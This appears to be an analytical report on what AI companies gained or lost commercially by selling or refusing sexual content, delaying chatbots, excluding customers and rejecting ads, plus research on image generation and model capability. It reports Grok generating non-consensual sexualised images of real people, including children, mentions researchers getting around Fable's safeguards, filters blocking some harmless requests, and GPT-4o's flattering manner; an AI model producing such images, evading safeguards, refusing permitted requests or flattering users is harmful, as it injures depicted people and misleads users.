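In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users on X tools for generating and editing images. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to remove the person's clothes. The model kept the face and the setting, invented a body, and posted the result in public. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eight days, or more than four a second, and that about 23,000 of them showed children.

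Grok's popularity grew during the scandal. According to heise online's *Media report*, daily downloads in the first three weeks of January were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) puts Grok's share of the American market at 17.8 percent in January, up from 14 percent in December. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows its share of daily chatbot app users rising from 12 to 15.2 percent. The two share figures come from the same research firm, so they don't independently confirm each other.

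The sexual images probably brought in some of these users. But the image editor also had innocent uses, and weeks of news coverage would have made people curious about almost any app. Grok had grown quickly throughout 2025, so it might have gained a point or two in January anyway.

xAI also tried to earn money from the demand. In January it began telling some users on X that they needed a subscription to generate images in replies, though 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* found it easy to get around the restriction. X later said it would block pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing in countries where such content is illegal.

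Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. More than 30 attorneys general from American states and territories told xAI to make sure Grok could no longer create such images and to delete those it had already made, in a letter published in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*.

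State governments sued later, with Virginia and Oregon filing on 23 November 2026 and New Mexico about a week after them (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. Its complaint reads, "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company responded that such images are abhorrent and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has decided who is right yet, but the account by Siddiqui and colleagues supports the claim that xAI used sexual content to attract users.

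Virginia and Oregon want the companies to pay penalties and hand over any illegal profits. If they succeed, xAI could lose whatever it earned from the images and still have to pay for its defence.

### xAI's accounts

xAI's finances became public because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the AI division, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion. Much of the revenue came from X's advertising. Without it, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates, the division brought in 6.7 percent of SpaceX's revenue, which would be about $1.25 billion.

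The losses grew as xAI expanded. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) reports that the AI division made $347 million in 2024, lost $1.24 billion in 2025 and lost another $609 million in the first quarter of 2026, not counting interest, taxes, share-based pay and the falling value of equipment. Most of the losses have little to do with Ani or the image scandal, since training models and running data centres costs far more than any companion product.

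SpaceX doesn't report how much Grok's sexual features earn. At the end of March 2026, Grok had 117 million monthly users, of whom 1.9 million, or 1.6 percent, were subscribers. Prices in the United States start at $10 a month. If subscribers paid $20 a month on average, subscriptions would bring in about $456 million a year. If a quarter of them subscribed for companions or explicit images, those features would account for about $115 million of that, less than 2 percent of the 2025 operating loss of the SpaceX division that runs Grok.

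Subscription revenue grew faster after the scandal began. Combined revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025, an average of about $91 million a quarter, and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. This is the strongest evidence in the accounts that the images may have raised revenue. But the figures include X's own subscriptions, and Grok was gaining users for other reasons.

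Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX blamed a temporary problem with its tools for advertisers, but the scandal may also have driven some advertisers away. If the scandal caused half of the fall, it cancelled out $50 million of the new subscription revenue.

Legal costs are also uncertain. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, only some of which concerned Grok's images. The full amount is more than four and a half times the hypothetical $115 million a year. SpaceX set it aside before the states sued, so it may have to add more. In its filing, the company warned that its "spicy" mode could harm its reputation and that it had already lost access to some markets because of misuse of its AI.

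Investors seem to have cared little about the scandal at first. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in early January 2026, while the images were still spreading, though investors had probably committed most of the money earlier. But a month later SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined business at more than $1 trillion. xAI's owner controls the company and doesn't mind fighting regulators, so the damage to its reputation was evidently easier to bear than it would have been for OpenAI, whose investors objected to erotica before it launched.

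### Companions for teenagers at Meta and Character.AI

Meta had a much larger audience for companions than xAI did. In September 2023 it put 28 AI characters into Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, some of them with celebrities' faces. Within a year it dropped the celebrity versions and let users create their own characters. As Sacra points out, Meta could add characters to apps that people already used, while Character.AI had to persuade them to download a new app.

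Meta doesn't charge for its AI characters and has never published what they earn. They could make money only indirectly, by keeping people in apps that show advertisements. They also brought Meta serious trouble in August 2025, when leaked internal rules showed that the company had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passage and began training its chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussion of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version with parental controls was ready.

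Character.AI had already gone further, after parents sued over the deaths of children who had used its chatbots. In October 2025, according to Sacra, it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, and from 25 November it banned them from these chats. It also began checking ages with face scans or identity documents. The company had said that fewer than a tenth of its users were minors. If they paid as much as everyone else, the ban would cost Character.AI up to $3 million a year. They probably paid less, but Character.AI relies on people sharing characters with their friends, so it may also lose some older users.

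### Refusals at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft refused to enter this market. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran its consumer AI business, said of erotic chatbots in October 2025, "That's just not a service we're going to provide." This was nine days after Altman promised erotica in ChatGPT, and Suleyman expected other companies to build such products. He had argued since that summer that developers should avoid making AI seem like a person, and the refusal fits that view.

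Refusing also cost Microsoft little. Its chatbot, Copilot, had a small consumer business, and Ariel found that the app's revenue grew by only 9 percent in summer 2025. A sexual companion might have made Copilot more popular, as Virginia claims xAI hoped one would for Grok. But the same $33 million a year would have equaled about one hour of Microsoft's revenue, and a scandal could have endangered far more valuable contracts with businesses and schools.

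OpenAI gave up something closer to an existing companion product when it retired GPT-4o, whose warm and often flattering manner had made many users attached to it. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

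That share of 800 million weekly users would be at most 800,000 people. If they had all paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year, or about 1 percent of its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. The real loss was surely much smaller, since many stayed and used a newer model. OpenAI also saved the cost of running an old model for a small group. Several of the lawsuits over users' deaths concerned GPT-4o, so retiring it may have reduced the company's expected legal costs by more than it lost in subscriptions.

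### How new laws reduced the value of these products

California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to make clear that a companion is software whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures, and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

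For Character.AI, $1,000 equals a year's revenue from about 670 users, so a single mistake that affected many people could use up much of what the company earns. The law also applies to large developers whose chatbots meet its definition, but they can spread the cost of age checks and safety staff over far more revenue than a small company that sells only companions.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. Erotic stories and invented adult characters remain legal, so xAI can still offer Ani in Europe. But the image editing that drew so much attention to Grok in January could now bring its seller a fine of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue under the EU's AI Act. For SpaceX, the maximum would be about $1.3 billion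 based on 2025 revenue, roughly eleven times the hypothetical $115 million from Grok's sexual features.

California's law makes companions more expensive to sell, while the European ban removes one kind of product from the market. Estimates based on 2025 revenue are therefore too high for a developer deciding now whether to sell these products, since some of that revenue came from services with fewer duties towards minors or weaker protections for people in photographs.

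### Did these products help anyone reach the frontier?

No company has clearly become more competitive at the frontier by selling companions or sexual content. Character.AI once trained its own large models, but it largely stopped after Google paid to hire its founders in 2024, and it now builds on models that others have released. Its 20 million users did not bring in enough money for it to keep competing at the frontier. Meta can afford to train frontier models because of its advertising business, which was enormous long before it had AI characters.

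Axios recounts that VHS beat Betamax in the home video market partly because Sony restricted adult recordings on Betamax, which suggests that refusing sexual content can be a costly mistake. A household usually bought one video recorder and needed films in the right format, so the format that allowed adult films could win the rest of its business too. A general chatbot loses less by leaving erotica to others, because someone can use ChatGPT for work and a specialised app for romance, often without paying for either.

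xAI comes closest to a counterexample, since Grok went from having no app of its own at the end of 2024 to more than a sixth of the American market by one measure. Most of that rise came before the image scandal, however, and Grok also had a capable new model and a place inside X. It remains far behind ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million *weekly* users compared with Grok's 117 million monthly ones.

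Companions and sexual images also paid for very little of xAI's computing power. The money came mainly from investors and, after the merger, from SpaceX. Morningstar calculates that the AI division spent $14 billion more cash than it brought in during 2025. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends $115 million in about half a day.

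xAI had built more computing capacity than its own products needed. Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centres, about 130 times the hypothetical revenue from Grok's sexual features. Gerut reports that the AI division's revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion, with computing leased to Anthropic and Google included in the total. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments alone would make up about half of the new figure. The frontier developer that sold companions now earns far more by renting chips to one that doesn't.

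## What did delayed chatbots, excluded customers and refused advertising cost?

The early delays were probably the most expensive of these decisions. Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot before ChatGPT existed but held it back, and neither has ever caught up with OpenAI among consumers. Anthropic later banned Chinese-controlled companies, refused the Pentagon's terms and rejected advertising. The ban and the rejection of advertising each cost it around 5 percent of its revenue or less. The Pentagon dispute could have cost more, but Anthropic's sales to other businesses soon grew by far more than it stood to lose.

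### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had a chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a language model trained on public conversations from social media. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and fitted the particular conversation. Meena's replies passed 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for people's replies and 56 percent for those of the best other chatbot tested. Google didn't release Meena, saying it wanted to weigh the risks first.

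Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the engineers behind Meena, helped develop it into a larger system, LaMDA, which Google announced in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had pressed the company to let the public try their chatbot and to build it into Google's voice assistant. Executives refused because they thought it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google hurried to release a chatbot only after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Its chatbot, Bard, used a small version of LaMDA and opened to the public about 16 weeks after ChatGPT.

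Google also had business reasons to wait. It earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and people might ignore those if a chatbot answered their questions. A chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google more than they would hurt a startup. When Bard's first promotional material contained an error about a space telescope in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, though the shares recovered within a few months.

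The delay cost Google little revenue at first. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2023 was $2 billion, less than 1 percent of Alphabet's revenue that year. Google's search revenue also kept growing, from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024.

Google's lasting loss from delaying its chatbot was in users, because ChatGPT became the chatbot most people tried first. OpenAI's run-rate revenue has since reached $50 billion, about 12 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. An earlier Google chatbot would have won only part of that, and it might have drawn people away from Google's own advertisements. But even a quarter of OpenAI's revenue would be more than $12 billion a year, many times what ElevenLabs or Midjourney earns.

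Google has closed much of the gap with ChatGPT, and Emarketer's forecast now places Gemini only about nine percentage points behind among American internet users. Google's search profits paid for the years of catching up. A startup without another source of income could not have waited so long and come this close.

### The price of bringing Shazeer back

In August 2024 Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion and that people at the company saw Shazeer's return as the main reason. Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leaders.

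Google's $2.7 billion is one of the few figures for what a developer pays when it loses staff by holding a product back. The sum was only 0.8 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, so Google could easily afford it. But it was more than OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2023, and most of Google's challengers could not have paid it.

The payment is still a poor measure of what the delay cost. Shazeer and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. All eight had left Google by 2023, so Shazeer might have gone even if the company had released LaMDA. The payment also covered buying out Character.AI's investors and hiring other researchers. But it leaves out whatever Google lost in the almost three years Shazeer was away.

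### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, when the company was about a year old. It used the model for safety research instead of selling it, because its leaders worried that a release would set off a race to build stronger models before anyone knew how to make them safe. ChatGPT set off that race anyway, and Anthropic began selling Claude to businesses in March 2023.

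Dario Amodei told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath in 2026 that delaying Anthropic's chatbot had been commercially very expensive and that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result. He did not give a figure. Anthropic had almost no revenue in 2022, so expressing the loss as a percentage of that year's revenue would mean little. At the end of 2023, its run-rate revenue was about $100 million and OpenAI's was $2 billion. If an earlier release had added revenue equal to a tenth of OpenAI's, Anthropic's revenue would have tripled.

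Anthropic might not have won that much. It was a small research company with few chips, whereas OpenAI had Microsoft's data centres and still struggled to keep ChatGPT running in its first weeks. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and it never found a large audience. Claude was probably a better chatbot, but nobody knows whether it would have caught on as ChatGPT did. Amodei also has some reason to stress the cost, since an expensive delay makes the company look more principled.

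Anthropic later recovered the revenue but not the consumers. It sold Claude to programmers and businesses, and its run-rate revenue is now $81 billion, well above OpenAI's. ChatGPT still has nearly seven times Claude's share of American internet users. Anthropic may have focused on businesses partly because it lost the consumer market so early, in which case the delay helped push it toward the more profitable customers. If so, that was luck, because nobody in 2022 could have known how much companies would pay for AI that writes code.

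### The restricted release of Mythos

By 2026 Anthropic had far more revenue at stake. In April it announced Mythos Preview but limited access to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its technical report on a model, without putting the model on sale. The company announced no plan for a commercial release.

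Anthropic still charged for access, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The output price was five times that of its Opus models. The company also promised participants $100 million in free use. That equals less than 1 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the real cost was lower because Anthropic paid only for the computing.

It also gave up sales to everyone outside the group until 9 June, when it released Fable 5, the version with safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, developers paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the new models ranked first on a leading index of overall ability.

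Anthropic's accounts show no sign that the two-month wait cost much. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when Fable was available for only three days, and grew far more slowly in the third, when it was available almost throughout. Competition and prices also changed between the two quarters, so Fable may still have helped revenue. But customers bought a great deal of Claude without it.

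An earlier release would also have needed more chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute rented at short notice costs "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Anthropic used $5 billion worth of this short-notice compute in the third quarter. If Fable had brought in more customers in April, Anthropic might have had to rent extra chips at similar prices, which would have reduced its profit on those sales.

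The safeguards themselves have a small continuing cost. Fable passes requests on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes Anthropic's admission that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Customers whose requests are redirected still get an answer, so Anthropic probably loses far less than 5 percent of Fable's revenue.

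### The forced withdrawal in June

The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's statement, which MLex (2026) published, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

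The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter to block the Amazon researchers' method. Mythos 5 at first returned only for American organisations. Anthropic did not choose this withdrawal, but it is a rough test of what a developer loses when its strongest models are unavailable for almost three weeks.

Reports on Anthropic's filings give no figure for lost sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus described the episode and warned it could happen again. The later filing attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

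A rough calculation also suggests a small loss. Anthropic took in an average of $127 million a day in the second quarter, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, and customers bought nothing else instead, Anthropic lost $230 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. The actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers presumably used Opus instead and subscribers would have had Fable at no extra charge until 22 June. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than twice the $230 million estimate.

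The withdrawal could have done more damage by frightening investors. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), an outside forecast made during the ban, kept its estimate of Anthropic's annual recurring revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. But it lowered the chance that the company would go public by that month from 88 to 78 percent. It also lowered the bottom of its range for the company's later market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after the ban ended. Anthropic went public in November, a month earlier than FutureSearch had expected, at about $1.5 trillion. The ban did no visible lasting harm, though investors still have to allow for another one.

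### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another country it doesn't serve. It argued that such companies might have to help Chinese military or intelligence services and could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

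An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later spoke of several hundred million. Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at $1.38 billion, or $5.5 billion at an annual rate. A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 5 percent of that.

The excluded customers would probably have increased their spending too, making their share of today's revenue larger than that small figure. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times as much as a year before. If the Chinese-controlled companies' spending had grown at the same rate, they would now be paying about $2.7 billion a year, or 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

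The true loss is probably smaller. Chinese-controlled companies had cheaper Chinese models to choose from, and Anthropic could sell its scarce chip time to other customers. The American government may also have eventually forced the same decision. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of future rules that could stop it from serving customers linked to China. If such rules take effect, the ban will have cost Anthropic only the sales it missed before then.

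These customers have not come back. Anthropic made up for losing them by selling more to other customers, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the government's response put much more revenue at risk. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and many of them also buy Claude for ordinary office work and programming.

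Anthropic sued in March, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated the losses for the court. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Rao expected hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone to be at risk, and that the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions". domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* adds that Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon's approval.

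If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would have been about 16 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's rate in the first quarter of 2026, far more, relative to sales, than the ban on Chinese-controlled companies cost. But Anthropic made this forecast when it needed to convince a judge that it faced serious harm, so the forecast may be closer to the worst case than to what the company expected.

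The formal order was narrower than Hegseth's threat. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the designation covered only work on defence contracts, so contractors could still use Claude elsewhere. Most legal experts thought the law did not support a wider ban. The military planned to phase out Claude over six months, which spread out the loss.

Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even a $3 billion loss would have been much smaller than its growth. In the prospectus, Anthropic still warns of "material revenue losses". The dispute also attracted customers, as many people sided with the company, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days of President Trump's order to stop using it. Consumers bring in a small part of Anthropic's revenue, so the new customers probably made up for only some of the lost government business.

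Anthropic has not regained the Pentagon's business. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work away from the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliation. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A victory could reassure contractors, but it wouldn't require the military to buy Claude.

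### Advertising

In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising a last resort and found the combination of advertisements and AI unsettling. In February 2026 the company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to Americans on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers.

Anthropic took the opposite position the same month, pledging to keep Claude free of advertisements. It argued that people tell a chatbot about private problems and difficult work, and that advertising would give the company a reason to keep them talking or steer them toward a purchase. The pledge is not permanent, but Anthropic said it would explain why if it ever had to change its mind.

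ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced a run rate of $1 billion at the end of August, less than 200 days after the launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the Christmas shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The $3 billion figure may reflect a brief peak, since shops spend much more than usual on advertising around Cyber Monday.

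Advertising still makes up only 4 to 6 percent of OpenAI's run-rate revenue of $50 billion. Its share of full-year revenue will be lower because the business started from nothing in February. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, and advertising has probably brought in less than $1 billion of that. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's total run rate hardly changed between late September and late November, even as its advertising business grew.

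Anthropic would earn much less from advertising than OpenAI because it has fewer consumers. If it earned a seventh of ChatGPT's advertising revenue, in line with Claude's share of American internet users, it would make about $290 million a year at ChatGPT's rate before the holidays. That is 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it made the pledge, and less than 0.4 percent today. Claude's users might be worth more to advertisers because many use it for work, but Anthropic would also need a sales team and software to place and measure advertisements.

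Advertising could also have paid for a more generous free version of Claude, which would have helped Anthropic attract more users. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for showing ads. But ChatGPT's ads bring in $2 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users, or about $2 per user. That pays for very little computing, and in 2026 Anthropic could earn more by selling its chip time to businesses.

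The pledge will cost Anthropic more if chatbot advertising keeps growing. If OpenAI's advertising revenue reached $20 billion a year, ten times the rate before the holidays, a seventh of it would be nearly $3 billion, or about 3.5 percent of Anthropic's current run-rate revenue.

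## Does leaving out image or voice generation make a model less capable?

Leaving out image generation probably makes a model only slightly less capable, if at all. In small experiments, learning to draw raised models' average scores on geometry and spatial questions by two or three points. But most published models that both read and make images are slightly worse at interpreting them than comparable models that only read them. Anthropic has no image generator, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 tied for first on a broad index of AI ability in November 2026.

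A developer that leaves out image or voice generation also skips the training for it, which might have improved the model's other abilities. For example, learning where the pedals go in a drawing of a bicycle might help a model answer questions about bicycles. If the general model is weaker without that training, the developer could lose customers who don't need image generation at all. Losing 1 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate revenue this way would cost $810 million a year, more than twice Midjourney's revenue in 2024.

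### How a model reads images without making them

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers and calculates with those lists. To let it read a picture, software cuts the picture into square patches, and a small network converts each patch into a list of the same length. With patches 32 pixels wide, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches, about the number of tokens in a page or two of text. The model can then relate any word in a question to any patch.

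Training gives the model a picture and a question, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right answer more likely. The model never has to produce a patch of an image. Claude Opus 5 is a model of this kind, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Training a model to answer questions about images rewards it only for noticing details that affect the answers. If no question concerns the stitching on a shoe, the model can ignore it. An image generator has to produce the whole shoe, including the stitching, so it may learn things that question-and-answer training leaves out.

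### Two networks or one

The simplest way to add pictures to a chatbot is to attach a separate diffusion model, which starts from random noise, as Sora did. The chatbot writes a description, and the diffusion model turns it into an image. Both may have learned from similar pictures and captions, but they have separate weights, so the developer can sell images without the chatbot gaining anything the diffusion model has learned about, for example, shadows.

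A unified model generates both text and images with one network. It is trained to predict the next word of a text and, in many designs, to remove noise from patches of an image. Both kinds of training adjust at least some of the same weights, so learning to generate images could improve how the model processes text.

In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested three such designs, all starting from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For two of the designs, they also trained one model only to read images and another only to generate them.

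| Design | Training | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial questions | Following drawing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for everything | Separate models | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 |
| One network for everything | Joint | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 |
| Own branch for all image patches | Separate models | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 |
| Own branch for all image patches | Joint | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 |
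| Own branch only for the picture being drawn | Joint | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 |

When everything went through one network, joint training slightly improved reading but made the pictures worse, lowering one picture-quality score from 7.05 to 5.92. When all image patches had their own branch, joint training improved drawing but made reading worse.

In the best design, the language network processed text and the pictures the model was reading, while a second branch processed only the picture it was drawing. The two branches exchanged information at every layer. Compared with the single network trained only to read, this model gained 1.7 points on visual and spatial questions and almost nothing on reading text. It was also trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, so ordinary drawing may not account for the whole gain.

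Using separate models can also make the pictures slightly worse. Wu and colleagues tested edits that require reasoning because the user implies a change without spelling it out. On the harder of two tests, one unified model scored 18.9, while a pair of models, one planning the edit and the other drawing it, scored 16.7. A company that passes such requests to a partner might lose some image quality, but its language model would be no worse at other work.

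### What learning to draw adds

The clearest gains came in subjects where reading and drawing need the same knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained a model on 965,000 geometry and maths problems, then trained another version that also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams. The second version averaged 69.1 across four geometry and maths tests, up from 66.1 for the first.

The researchers also turned the same drawing examples into text exercises, in which the model described a diagram or the change between two diagrams. The model trained on these exercises averaged 67.5. About half of the gain therefore came from training on more diagrams, which a developer could do without teaching its model to draw.

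The gain was smaller for questions about three-dimensional space. Learning tasks such as drawing a room from a new viewpoint raised the average score over nine tests from 57.2 to 59.0. Another experiment used SVG, the text format in which Claude draws many of its diagrams. When a model also learned to produce pictures from SVG code, its score for writing code to match a picture rose slightly, from 80.6 to 81.7.

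These gains may not carry over to frontier models. Qwen3-1.7B is much smaller, and about half of the training material in each experiment was on the subject being tested. A frontier model has already been trained on far more geometry, so drawing may help it less.

A developer can also train a model to generate images without offering image generation as a product. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) proposes training a model to redraw each picture it sees and to map how far away everything in it is, in order to improve the model's understanding. Users don't need to see the results. If this kind of training proves valuable at large scale, Anthropic could adopt it and still offer no image generator.

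### Models that draw often read worse

The largest comparison of finished models, *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested more than 30 models on 3,000 questions about images, in subjects chosen because drawing might help, including mazes, geometry and optical illusions. It compared each unified model with the image-reading model it came from or, failing that, the closest available one.

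Of the 17 unified models that answered directly, without generating an image first, 13 scored below their counterparts. OmniGen2 scored 32.0 percent against its counterpart's 34.5, and MammothModa2 did worst, with 30.0 against 37.8. Two of the 17 have identical scores in every category, which looks like a copying error, but most of the other 15 also scored below their counterparts.

Four models did better than their counterparts. Bagel, for example, scored 35.8 percent against 33.4 percent. But Bagel was built from a text-only model, so its counterpart was a substitute from another developer, and the difference may have little to do with image generation.

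Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two kinds of training. They doubt that the models forgot how to read images, because the developers had kept training them to do so. But the unified models also differ from their counterparts in training data, so the comparison isolates the effect of drawing less well than Wu and colleagues' experiments do. Both studies found that unified models tend to do better on spatial tasks.

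### Knowledge that stays in the pictures

The most direct test of whether learning to generate images adds to what a model can answer in text used facts that existed only in pictures. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. They trained three unified models to draw the jersey from a caption that gave the player's name but not the number, then asked for the number in text-only questions.

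The three models drew the right detail in 31, 54 and 61 percent of cases but gave the right answer in words in only 9, 15 and 20 percent. Random guessing would have scored 16 percent. One model, SenseNova-U1, drew 88 percent of the jersey numbers correctly but could not state any of them. Earlier researchers had named this problem "modal aphasia".

Extra training helped somewhat. Li and colleagues trained the models on worked examples for half of the facts, in which the model drew the object, looked at its drawing and then answered. On the other half, correct answers rose to 17, 27 and 29 percent when the models answered in words alone, and to 21, 41 and 35 percent when they could draw first.

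The models had therefore stored some facts that they could use only by drawing. A frontier developer trains on far more images, many with detailed captions, and might see more of that knowledge carry over to text. But adding an image generator doesn't make everything the model learns from pictures available in its written answers.

### Drawing before answering

A model that can draw might use sketches to think, as people do with geometry problems. In Wen and colleagues' tests, sketching usually lowered scores, because wrong sketches misled the models. Ovis-U1's score fell from 32.2 to 24.2 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 39.0 to 35.4 percent when it used OpenAI's image generator. Sketching did help some models with mazes, where Bagel's score rose from 2 to 28 percent.

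Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of models' sketches separately from their ability to use them in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* They used six kinds of puzzle, including mazes and sliding blocks, at three levels of difficulty. Sketches helped unified models on some easy puzzles but not reliably on harder ones. Most of the open unified models still failed when given accurate sketches, so poor drawing was not their main problem.

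Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reads images but doesn't make them, benefited much more from the same help. It solved 25 percent of the easy mazes by reasoning in text, and 90 percent when the researchers gave it a copy of each maze with a grid and coordinates. Claude can write a short program that draws a grid over a picture, so for puzzles like these, a model can get a useful sketch without an image generator.

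### Do video generators learn physics?

Video might teach a model more than still pictures can, because it shows how things move. To continue a clip of a glass sliding off a table, a model has to predict in some way that the glass will fall. Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview with Sora's builders describes the model's small blocks of video as building "internal world simulators".

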